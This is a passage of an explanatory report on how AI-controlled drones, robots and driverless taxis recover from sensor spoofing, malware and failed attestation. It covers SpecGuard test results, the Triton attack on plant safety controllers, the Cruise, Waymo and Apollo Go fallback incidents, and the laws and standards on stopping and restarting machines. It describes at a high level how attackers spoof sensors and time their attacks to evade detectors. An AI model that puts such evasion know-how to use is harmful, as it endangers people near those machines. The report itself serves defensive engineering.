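| Rules broken, small or slowly growing errors | 14.8% | 69.5–90% |

None of SpecGuard's failed recoveries under large errors ended in a collision. With the two best earlier methods, 81% of the failed recoveries did, or about 44% of all attacked missions. The demonstration with the circling drone therefore makes the earlier methods look better than they are. They could prevent the first crash, but among obstacles the vehicle often hit something later.

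SpecGuard had an advantage in this comparison because its training covered the rules the team used to judge all the methods. However, two of the three researchers had helped develop two of the earlier methods, so they at least knew how to run those properly. Further tests make the result more convincing. When the team combined SpecGuard's reconstructed sensor data with the vehicle's original controller, recovery fell to 45.8%, so the learned controller contributes a great deal. A version trained in suburbs and tested among high-rise buildings broke the rules in 14% of cases, about as often as before.

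SpecGuard was also tested in 20 missions each on a real drone and a real ground vehicle, with the false readings added in software. The drone recovered in 18 missions and the vehicle in all 20, without any collisions. With so few missions, the vehicle's true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. SpecGuard increased the drone's processor time by about 15% and its mission time by less than 7%.

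SpecGuard reverses the roles in the Simplex architecture by using a conventional autopilot for normal operation and a neural network as the backup. No one has calculated a recoverable set for the network, so it is supported by a 92% success rate in simulation instead of a proof. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for a small drone over a field, since a proven backup that needs correct sensors would not help at all.

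### What has to be true for recovery to work

The methods trust different parts of the machine.

| Method | What the attacker may control | What has to be trustworthy | Needs an attack detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The main controller | Switch, backup, sensors | No |
| Timed restarts | All software after start-up | Stored software, timer, sensors | No |
| Protected backup | Software outside the protected part | Protected part, sensors | No |
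| Gecko | Memory of the control program | Operating system, hardware, sensors | Yes |
| Virtual sensors | One or more sensors | Software, physical model | Yes |
| SpecGuard | One sensor | Software, the other sensors | Yes |

The assumptions in every row exclude an attacker who installs malware and falsifies the satellite signal at the same time. Combining two methods might help, but they can interfere with each other. For instance, a restart erases the history SpecGuard uses to rebuild the state, unless a protected component saves that history.

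All the methods also rely on some knowledge of how the machine moves. In the vehicle example, the switch assumes that the brakes achieve 5 m/s². If a wet floor reduces this to 3 m/s² and the main controller accelerates until the switch hands control to the backup, the vehicle hits the wall at about 6.5 m/s, even though the switch worked as intended. Engineers can assume weaker brakes from the start, but the backup then intervenes earlier and the machine gets less done. Loads, tyre wear and damage also change how the machine moves, and an attack may come just after a collision, when the model is least accurate.

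A wrong sensor can be as harmful as weak brakes. If the distance sensor overstates the distance by 5 m, the backup takes over when the vehicle is 6.4 m from the wall, and the vehicle hits it at up to 7.1 m/s. A second, different sensor would reveal a disagreement, but the machine may be unable to tell which of the two is wrong. More sensors help less if an attacker can deceive several at once. When Dash and colleagues attacked satellite positioning and the gyroscope together, SpecGuard broke rules in 24% of 600 missions.

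Gecko, virtual sensors and SpecGuard do nothing until a detector reports an attack. If the detector misses one, false data or malicious software stays in control of the machine. If the alarm comes late, a slow attack may already have distorted the stored history, and the machine then rebuilds its state from false values. If the detector blames the wrong sensor, the machine discards good readings and relies on the false ones.

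False alarms are likely to be much more frequent than attacks, so a recovery method also has to be safe when nothing is wrong. Dash and colleagues deliberately set off false alarms in their 500 attack-free missions, and SpecGuard followed all the rules in every one. A virtual sensor can do worse, because after a false alarm the drone replaces a good position reading with an estimate that gets less accurate every second. The machine should therefore return to its real sensors soon after a false alarm, but an attacker who pauses for a few seconds may cause the software to decide that a real alarm was false. Whether the machine may resume work without a person's approval is a separate decision.

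## What happened when deployed systems stopped themselves?

In 2017, the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant shut the plant down because a check of their own software had failed. The plant had no AI, but the event resembles a failed attestation and ended in a safe stop. Three fallbacks by driverless taxis have since made headlines, two in San Francisco and one in Wuhan, China. There is no evidence that any of these began with a failed attestation.

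### Triton, 2017

Many plants have one set of controllers that runs the process and a separate safety instrumented system that shuts it down if, for example, the pressure rises too high. In August 2017, attackers got into the safety system at a plant in Saudi Arabia. CircleID's *Triton cyberattack causes disruption to critical infrastructure* (2017) quotes the findings of the security firm FireEye, which named the malware Triton. The attackers had gained remote access to an engineering workstation, the computer staff use to program the safety controllers, and used it to reprogram them.

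The controllers were Schneider Electric Triconex models, which run the same program on redundant processors. When the application code failed a validation check, some controllers entered a failed safe state, which automatically shut down the process. The owner started an investigation, which uncovered the malware.

The validation check differed from attestation because the processors compared their code with each other instead of sending signed evidence to an outside verifier. Such a comparison shows only whether the copies differ, so on its own it would not have revealed malware that had changed every copy in the same way.

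The attackers probably did not mean to stop the plant. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that FireEye had "moderate confidence" that they shut it down inadvertently while developing the ability to cause physical damage. Israel Defense's *Hackers Attempted to Trigger Saudi Plant Explosion* relays a New York Times investigation, which reported that all the investigators thought the attack was most likely meant to cause a deadly explosion. The failed check and the shutdown are established facts, but the attackers' intent is a matter of judgement. If FireEye is right, the check caught a mistake in the attack, and a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed.

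The controllers reported an "MP (main processor) diagnostic failure". An engineer could easily mistake that for a hardware fault, replace a part and restart the plant with the attackers still inside its safety system. FireEye's findings explain the August shutdown, but they do not establish whether the plant had already stopped once and restarted before anyone discovered the intrusion, how long it stayed shut down, or what the owner changed afterwards.

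### Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise was General Motors' driverless-taxi company. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi steered right and braked hard, but still hit her. It stopped, then drove on towards the side of the road with the woman underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

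The car's second movement was its fallback response to the crash. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that a collision detection subsystem determined what the car did after a collision. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was, depending on who else was involved, which part of the car had been struck and how severe the collision seemed. In this case, the subsystem wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, which triggered the pullover.

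The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the woman had dropped out of view of the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and that the left wheel ran over her before the car first stopped. The car then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at 7.7 mph (12 km/h). It also failed to detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Carrier Management (2024) lists the same three errors, about the woman's location, the point of impact and the car's own location. If the car had located itself correctly, it might not have moved again after the first stop.

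Nobody could have stopped the car remotely in time. It would have covered the 20 feet in 1.8 s at a constant 7.7 mph, or in about 3.5 s if it sped up evenly to that speed over the first half of the distance and braked evenly over the second. A remote operator would have had to notice the collision, understand that somebody was under the car and send a stop command within that time.

Pulling over is usually a better fallback than stopping in a lane, and the car did so much as its designers intended. But the decision to pull over was based on a mistaken picture of the scene. When the sensors lose a pedestrian immediately after an impact, the road ahead can look clear even though she is under the car. A post-crash rule should therefore treat a missing pedestrian as a reason to stay stopped.

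Cruise and Exponent agree on the sequence of events, but there was a dispute about what Cruise had told the authorities. According to Cruise's own summary, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly on the ground that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the media. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer's study of the crash, draws on the resulting 109-page legal report and 86 redacted pages of technical analysis. Cruise paid for both, but their technical findings are unflattering to the company, which makes them more credible. Koopman adds that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and the company cut its workforce by 24%.

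Cruise needed about three weeks to search its driving data and simulate similar crashes. It paused its whole driverless fleet on 26 October, two days after California had suspended the permits. The recall covered 950 copies of the driving system. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of 950 cars drove 50,000 miles a year (an invented figure), the fleet would cover 47.5 million miles a year, and such a collision could be expected once every two and a half months to two years.

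Cruise responded with a software update that it says would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. It installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before that fleet returned to service. The company later ceased operations.

### Waymo, San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote employee to confirm that it can go. The car stays stopped until it receives an answer.

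Waymo introduced this check as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says it worked in smaller outages. On 20 December, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but sent so many requests that the answers came late. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in autonomous vehicles, that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it.

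Not all of these stops occurred at dark signals, and Waymo attributes some to congestion or other drivers. Even if all of them had been at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings. The fleet coped with most junctions, but the stops caused serious trouble in a city already full of traffic jams.

The city's account comes from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote for itself, the police, the fire department and the emergency managers. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) includes the mayor's text messages to Waymo's co-chief executive. The following timeline draws on these two sources and Waymo's filing.

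| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:00 | Signals start to fail, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems | Waymo |
| After 14:20 | Firefighters at the substation have to move a Waymo car so that more units can get through | SFMTA |
| About 15:00 | Waymo begins to recall cars because its own sites are losing power | Waymo |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level | Waymo |
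| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled car and arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car that is blocking the way to a fire, and are still on hold ten minutes later | SFMTA |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service | Waymo |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars | SFMTA |
| 20:24 | Waymo tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear | Mass Transit |

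Waymo's co-chief executive added that her teams had cleared the locations before 7 pm. That may be true of the places the mayor had named, but reports kept coming in from elsewhere. Suspending the service stopped new trips but left the cars on the streets, and a car returning to the depot could still meet unlit traffic signals. Waymo therefore told the cars to pull over and brought them back in waves. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

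SFMTA identified 42 incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven of them, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. The hotline had already failed in June 2025, when five calls brought no effective response until the mayor sent a text.

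These figures are better evidence that harm occurred than of how much. SFMTA believes it failed to record many incidents because staff had more urgent work. But it acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Dispatchers received about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, and most of those calls had nothing to do with driverless cars.

The number of cars that stopped in intersections is uncertain because sources disagree about what a widely reported number, 63, counts. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives it as the number of cars that stopped in intersections waiting for human commands. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives it as the minimum number of times somebody had to retrieve a car. SFCTA's meaning fits Waymo's filing better, since 4% of 1,593 is 64, and Waymo says that the retrievals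 include cars parked out of the way of traffic. SFCTA also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

Sources also disagree about the mobile network's role. CBS News reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the 5G network failed, and that most of them then pulled over and parked. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) likewise mentions failed mobile networks. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not mention the network.

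Both causes may have contributed. A poor connection makes each request take longer, so the same staff can answer fewer of them. However, more than 1,500 stops ended with the car driving on, which makes a complete loss of contact across the area unlikely unless most of those cars had not needed help. About 70 remote employees were on duty at any one time for Waymo's whole fleet, which a Reuters analysis carried by Cyprus Mail put at more than 2,500 vehicles.

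The remedy depends on the cause. More staff would shorten the queue but would not help a car without a network connection. Waymo's main changes reduce the need for cars to ask staff for help. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there request fewer confirmations, and an internal alert warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. At a hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said that cars in such a region need not contact remote staff at all (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). That removes the bottleneck, but it also removes a human check at junctions where other drivers may behave unpredictably. The blackout message also has to reach the cars, ideally before the network fails.

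Waymo accepted full responsibility for the city's difficulty reaching the company on the evening of the blackout. It denies that the blackout raised a safety problem for the regulator to address, but San Francisco wants the regulator to demand emergency plans.

### Baidu Apollo Go, Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go's driverless taxis began to stop in the middle of the road in Wuhan, the service's largest site. The Chinese internet company Baidu runs Apollo Go. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times) reports that calls to the police started at about 9 pm and that more than 100 cars stopped. The police gave "system malfunction" as the preliminary cause and did not elaborate.

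Some of the cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but passengers who got out would have had to cross that traffic on foot, and those who stayed risked being hit from behind. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, some passengers called the police, and local media said some spent nearly two hours in their cars.

Calling for help did not work reliably. One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in about five minutes, waited ten, then pressed the SOS button and reached an employee within seconds. Ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that the system repeatedly cut off another passenger's emergency calls, and that this passenger needed more than 20 attempts to get through to the company's telephone line.

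The Chinese commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026) gives the most specific explanation. It attributes the stoppage to a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud, which triggered the minimal-risk response and stopped the cars where they were, but it cites no source. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) provides some support, since the passenger who reached an employee says the employee mentioned a network fault. The same article quotes an unnamed industry insider who thinks an unexpected event probably triggered a safety self-check. The two explanations are compatible, because the self-check could have detected a lost connection.

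A failed software check would also fit the word "self-check", but nobody has claimed that one occurred. On 2 April, an official at the city's transport bureau said the authorities were investigating and would publish the results. Those results could settle the matter, but they have not appeared. In July, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report, reported that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause. By early September, according to FintecDaily, Baidu had not explained the cause or what it had changed.

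Accounts also conflict on whether the stopped cars caused crashes. The Chinese commentary mentions several rear-end collisions, and a Korean report, ETNews' *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (2026), mentions them more cautiously. The police said only that nobody was injured, which would be consistent with minor collisions. Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), from the Spanish news agency EFE, says there were no accidents or injuries. The reports of crashes remain unconfirmed without a police record of individual collisions.

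The share of the fleet that stopped is uncertain. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, whereas the Los Angeles Times reports hundreds. If the larger figure is right, about a tenth of the fleet stopped. A complete cloud failure would probably have stopped more cars, unless most of the others were parked at that hour. A fault that affected only one part of the network or one group of cars would explain the number more easily.

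Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan on 1 April, and the Chinese authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi permits until they had reviewed the whole industry. Residents saw Apollo Go cars on the road again from early July, some with safety drivers. In early August, passengers could book rides in three outlying districts. FintecDaily describes this as a partial return that avoids the busy centre. In Caidian, one of the three districts, users could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car.

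### One vehicle and a hundred vehicles

Other drivers can steer around a single taxi that stops in a lane, but many taxis that stop together can close roads completely. The number of closures grows much faster than the number of taxis. Suppose that a city has 200 narrow places on two-lane roads, and that a place closes when a taxi is stopped in each lane. If ten taxis stop at random in these places, they close 0.11 of them on average, so most such events close none. If 100 taxis stop, they close about ten places at once, nearly 90 times as many.

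A large fleet stop also overwhelms the people who could clear it. In San Francisco, the cars shared a pool of remote staff and the city's dispatchers shared one hotline, so each additional stopped car lengthened the wait for all the others. A test with one car would not have shown either problem. According to ETNews, the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr argued after the Wuhan stoppage that a safe stop may be right for one car but still endanger a city's traffic when dozens of cars stop at once.

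An earthquake could be worse than the San Francisco blackout because it might damage roads and mobile masts when many more people need ambulances. Philip Koopman, who wrote the study of the Cruise crash, told Reuters that the blackout was "just a shot across the bow". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Backup staff at a second site would help if the first had a long queue or a power cut, but they could not reach a car whose radio link was dead.

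The fallback has to depend on what has failed. After an impact with a person, the car's picture of the scene may be wrong, so moving is dangerous, and the Cruise car should have stayed where it was. After a lost connection, the cameras, steering and driving software may all be sound, and the car can often pull over without help. CBS News reports that most of the Waymo cars did so. A car in the middle lane of a ring road should leave that lane if it can do so safely. If cars stopped and waited after anything unusual, the next network failure could leave even more of them standing in traffic.

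A failed attestation across a fleet could stop as many cars as a network failure, but it would be harder to handle because the software needed to drive the cars out of traffic would be suspect. If a separate backup stops every car immediately, the result could resemble what happened in Wuhan. A backup that can keep a car in its lane and bring it to a shoulder or a quieter road would avoid this, as long as it does not depend on the suspect software.

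## What do laws and standards require?

European, Chinese and Californian rules require AI-controlled machines or vehicles to have a way of stopping, and several also require protection against tampering. None of the texts in this section specifies what a machine must do if it fails attestation while moving.

Unlike a law, a standard is voluntary until a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. The EU connects the two through harmonised standards, which it lists in its Official Journal. If a manufacturer follows one, the authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may use another method but must show that it is adequate.

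EN 50742, which covers protecting machines against corruption of their software and data, is meant to become such a standard. The draft, *Safety of machinery* (2026) from CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards committee, was open for comments until 27 February 2026. CENELEC had not published the final standard by June.

| Text | What it covers | Legal force | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
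| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Robots and other machines, but not road vehicles | Binding | 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | High-risk AI systems | Binding | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| ISO 10218, ISO 13850, ISO 13849-1 | Industrial robots, emergency stops, safety controls | Voluntary | Already published |
| EN 50742 | Protection of machines against corruption | Draft, voluntary once published | Not yet fixed |
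| UN Regulation No. 185 | Automated vehicles | Binding in countries that apply it | End of January 2027 at the earliest |
| California Vehicle Code, section 38753 | Driverless cars and the emergency services | Binding | 1 July 2026 |
| Chinese standard GB 44721-2026 | Cars, buses and lorries that drive themselves | Binding | 1 July 2027 |

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies to machines that manufacturers place on the market from its starting date. A robot already working in a factory does not have to meet it unless somebody substantially modifies the robot.

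The two dates for the AI Act come from the Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in water and electricity supply, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The political agreement behind the Omnibus reportedly also removed machinery from the Act's direct application, leaving the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Articles 14 and 15 would then affect a factory robot only through those additions. Those articles also do not apply directly to road vehicles.

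### A machine must have a stop

Under the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, every machine needs a control that brings it safely to a complete stop and takes priority over the start controls. Once stopped, the machine must cut the energy supply to its actuators unless it has to keep the power on, as in a category 2 stop. In that case, it must monitor and maintain the stopped condition. A humanoid that balances on its motors would have to keep the power on and meet this requirement.

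Most machines also need an emergency stop. The regulation exempts hand-held machines and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Under the regulation, an emergency stop may back up other safeguards but cannot replace them.

ISO 13850 also requires the emergency stop to be available at all times, override all other functions, and reach at least performance level c. This reliability grade from ISO 13849-1 corresponds to one to three dangerous failures per million hours of operation. That rate covers only random faults, so it doesn't measure how well the stop would resist an attacker.

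ISO 10218 requires an industrial robot to have an emergency stop and a separate protective stop. The 2025 edition includes cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect the robot's safety.

The Machinery Regulation has additional rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless warehouse truck. Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to stop and start the machine remotely or move it to a safe position. The machine must send the supervisor enough information to follow its movements, and alert them to dangerous situations. The machine must not operate when this supervisory function is inactive. Read literally, the last rule means that a network failure could halt every truck on a site, so the operator needs to plan for that stop as well.

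Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A button on a screen could satisfy this wording even if malware could intercept the command. Whether the button must work during an attack depends on the rules about tampering.

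### Tampering must not lead to danger

The 2006 directive did not mention deliberate attacks on a machine's control system. The new regulation does, in two places in Annex III.

- Section 1.1.9 requires that connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must protect software and data that are critical for safety against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must be able to identify its safety-relevant software at any time and collect evidence of changes to it.
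- Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", where the circumstances and risks make this appropriate. If a machine learns or changes its own behaviour, it must not act outside its defined task and movement space.

Draft EN 50742 describes how a manufacturer could reach these goals. The designer assigns each safety function a level from 0 to 3, depending on how easily an attack could succeed and how serious the harm would be. CENELEC does not allow designers to argue that nobody would want to attack the machine. Each level has its own requirements for checking software.

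| Level | Typical situation | Check of software and critical settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Completely isolated safety system | None |
| 1 | Attack possible only in very specific circumstances | At start-up, for example with a checksum |
| 2 | Attack reasonably likely | At start-up and periodically, for example with a checksum |
| 3 | Attack very likely or almost certain, for example over the internet | Cryptographic, at start-up and periodically |

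An ordinary checksum is good at finding accidental errors but offers little protection against an attacker, who can calculate a new checksum for the altered software. Level 2 partly compensates by requiring the machine to verify the origin of critical software at installation. The draft sets no interval for the periodic checks at levels 2 and 3, so a check every minute or every month would fit the wording.

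The draft also prohibits security measures that impair functional safety. Its example is a cryptographic function that slows the response of a safety function. Attestation involves the same conflict between measurement and control. A manufacturer would have to show that the checks leave enough time for the machine to stop.

For remote attestation, the draft standard would cover the machine's interface to an external verifier but not the verifier itself, because it excludes external systems and services. It also would not cover what the user does with the machine. A robot could therefore meet the standard even if its operator runs a badly protected verifier.

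The machine must keep its records of software changes for five years. Under the draft, these records do not have to include stops triggered by safeguards such as light curtains. After an incident, investigators might be able to tell from this log when the software changed but not when the machine stopped.

Article 15 of the AI Act covers attacks that a software hash cannot reveal, including manipulated training data and inputs designed to make a model err. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks. The article does not require the response to include stopping the machine.

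### The stop must lead to a safe state

Under the Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Where necessary, the stop must trigger protective movements, such as opening a pair of rollers that has caught somebody's hand. A workpiece or tool must not fall or fly off, and a power failure must not create a dangerous situation. The manufacturer must work out what these requirements mean for each machine.

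The new regulation is more flexible about wireless control than the old directive. The directive required an automatic stop when the machine no longer received correct control signals. The regulation requires only that a failed or faulty connection not lead to a hazardous situation. A machine may therefore drive out of an aisle before it stops, if it can do so safely.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this, but does not always require them.

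For industrial plants there is more specific advice, published in December 2025 by nine cybersecurity and law-enforcement agencies from seven countries. The lead agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, are American and Australian. Their guidance recommends that operators

- provide mechanisms that return any AI-controlled process to conventional automation or manual control,
- set thresholds at which the plant stops using the AI, for instance when its outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety, and
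- add the ways in which the AI can fail to their safety procedures and incident plans, including how to bypass or replace it.

Returning to manual control works only if staff can still run the plant by hand. The agencies warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose these skills, and recommend training to preserve them. They advise that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants. The guidance is voluntary and does not override any law. Operators set their own thresholds for switching away from AI, so two plants that follow the guidance could stop using the same AI at very different points.

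#### Automated vehicles

The UN vehicle forum adopted Regulation No. 185 on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is not yet in force. The formal notification of 30 July gives participating countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). If no more than a fifth object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027.

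The new regulation contains few pass-or-fail tests for vehicles. It relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, in-service monitoring and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Manufacturers need an audited safety management system and must show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026).

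Some vehicles under these rules need a person who can take over on request. If that person does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a minimal risk condition. This description comes from *The UN GTR for ADS*, a page by AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security products. The page covers a parallel UN text for countries with other approval systems.

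A vehicle can reach this condition in an unsafe location. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an engineering association's proposal on which events manufacturers must report, notes that the draft regulation did not require a report when this happened and did not define "unsafe location". On this reading, a robotaxi that stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, as some did in Wuhan, would have completed its fallback successfully. The manufacturer might still have to report the event for another reason, such as a collision.

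The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own binding approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The current version dates from March 2026. The original version required the vehicle to stop in the safest possible place, braking at no more than 4 m/s² except briefly or after a severe failure.

China's GB 44721-2026 covers vehicles that need a driver ready to take over (level 3) and vehicles that need no driver within their operating area (level 4). Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that the standard requires these vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, and sets rules for starting and carrying out a minimal-risk strategy. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) describes a February draft under which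 a level 3 car whose driver does not respond must be able to move out of the way of traffic and stop.

The most relevant clause for a network failure is in the June draft. According to the Chinese commentary on the Wuhan stoppage, it required the car to choose a reasonable response by itself if communication became unstable or remote assistance failed. The standards authorities issued the final version on 30 July. TechNode reports that the final text is public and covers remote assistance, but neither TechNode nor Global Times mentions this clause. The clause is therefore evidence of what the drafters intended in June, but only the final text can show what manufacturers must do from July 2027. Stopping in a live lane whenever the connection fails would be hard to reconcile with the June wording, unless the car had no safer option.

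In Shanghai, companies testing or demonstrating driverless vehicles must send staff to an immobilised vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). The guide's compiler developed it with language models and describes it as not authoritative. The guide also reports that Shanghai requires one remote safety officer per vehicle, or one for up to three vehicles with approval. With one officer for every three vehicles, a fleet of 2,500 cars would need more than 830 officers. Waymo had about 70 remote employees on duty for a fleet of that size, though they responded to requests from cars and did not supervise each car continuously.

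California requires a manufacturer to certify that its car can alert the operator when the self-driving system fails, and can come to a complete stop if the operator does not take over. For driverless cars, the regulations use the concept of a minimal risk condition.

Since July 2026, section 38753 of the Vehicle Code has required companies to maintain a dedicated telephone line for the emergency services and to equip each driverless car with a voice link to a remote operator who can immobilise or move the car. Companies must also direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an official emergency message. These duties address the problems San Francisco had in the blackout of December 2025, but an instruction cannot reach a car that has lost its network connection.

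### Restart must be deliberate

Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine may normally start only when someone operates a control provided for that purpose. The same rule applies to restarting after a stop, whatever caused the stop. However, machines in automatic mode may restart without human intervention if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. Many AI-controlled machines work in automatic mode, so the law does not generally require a person to restart them.

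The exception does not cover emergency stops. Under both the Machinery Regulation and ISO 13850, the stop command must remain in force until somebody resets the emergency stop device. The reset must only permit a restart, not start the machine. ISO 13850 also requires the person to reset the device where the stop was triggered, which brings them close to where somebody saw a danger.

After a protective stop, ISO 13849-1 requires a manual reset, a deliberate human action that clears the stop, if the risk assessment shows that one is necessary. The reset must meet several conditions:

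- It works only if all safety functions and safeguards are operating.
- It does not set anything in motion. A separate command starts the machine.
- The reset control is outside the danger zone, at a point from which the person can see that nobody is inside.

These conditions suit a fenced robot cell, where a person can check for danger by looking. After a failed attestation, the danger may be altered software, which a person can't see even with a clear view of an empty cell. Requiring all safety functions to be operating helps only if the machine has a trustworthy way to check them.

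Vehicle rules differ considerably on restarting after a safe stop. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping by level 3 cars, requires manual input before the car can move off after a minimal risk manoeuvre. The driver can use the automated system again only after switching the vehicle off and on. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles were less strict, and let a vehicle leave its minimal risk condition once either a person or the driving system's own checks confirmed that the cause had gone. Those self-checks could give a false result if the driving system was compromised.

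### No specific rule for failed attestation

None of these texts requires a particular response when a verifier rejects a machine's evidence or receives no answer. A few provisions come close.

- At level 3, draft EN 50742 requires a secure boot process and gives "rollback or safe state upon verification failure" as an example of what this may include. *Rollback* means returning to an earlier, approved version of the software.
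- UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates for vehicles, requires that a vehicle can restore the previous version or enter a safe state after a failed or interrupted update.
- IEC 62443-3-3, a security standard for industrial control systems, requires the ability to set outputs to a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. Manufacturers who choose the second of EN 50742's two compliance methods would have to meet this requirement for their safety functions.

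A machine is usually standing still when it starts up or receives an update, so a robot that fails its check at start-up can remain off. A periodic check that fails is harder to handle when a robot is carrying a load or a car is on a motorway. EN 50742 requires periodic checks at its two highest levels but does not state what must happen if one fails.

The IEC 62443-3-3 requirement to switch to a predetermined state can apply to a moving machine, but only once normal operation has broken down. Malware may leave a controller working normally for weeks before it does anything harmful. During that time the hash is wrong but the machine still behaves normally, so the condition for switching is not met. An unanswered challenge does not by itself meet the condition either.

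Under the Machinery Regulation, neither a foreseeable attack nor a lost connection may lead to a hazardous situation, so a manufacturer that installs attestation has to cover failed attestation in its risk assessment. An attacker could cause harm if the machine keeps running as normal after the failure, but if it stops abruptly, the security measure might itself cause harm, which the draft of EN 50742 would prohibit. The manufacturer has to choose a response between these two and document its reasons.

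Regulators may soon have a chance to add a rule for vehicles. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that seven parties, including China, the EU and the United States, asked in November 2026 for a mandate to revise the UN rules, with final drafts due by January 2029. Given the danger of a fleet-wide stop, a good rule would require manufacturers to specify separate responses to a wrong hash and a missing answer for each situation in which the vehicle operates. It would also require them to state how long the vehicle may continue without a valid result.

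## When should a person have to restart the machine?

The EU Machinery Regulation lets machines in automatic mode restart by themselves after most stops, provided this does not create a hazard. Manufacturers and operators therefore often have to decide whether a person must approve a restart. "Restart" can also mean different things. An operator might sensibly allow a stopped driverless taxi to leave a traffic lane but forbid it to drive to its next passenger, although the taxi is moving again in both cases.

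### The case for a person

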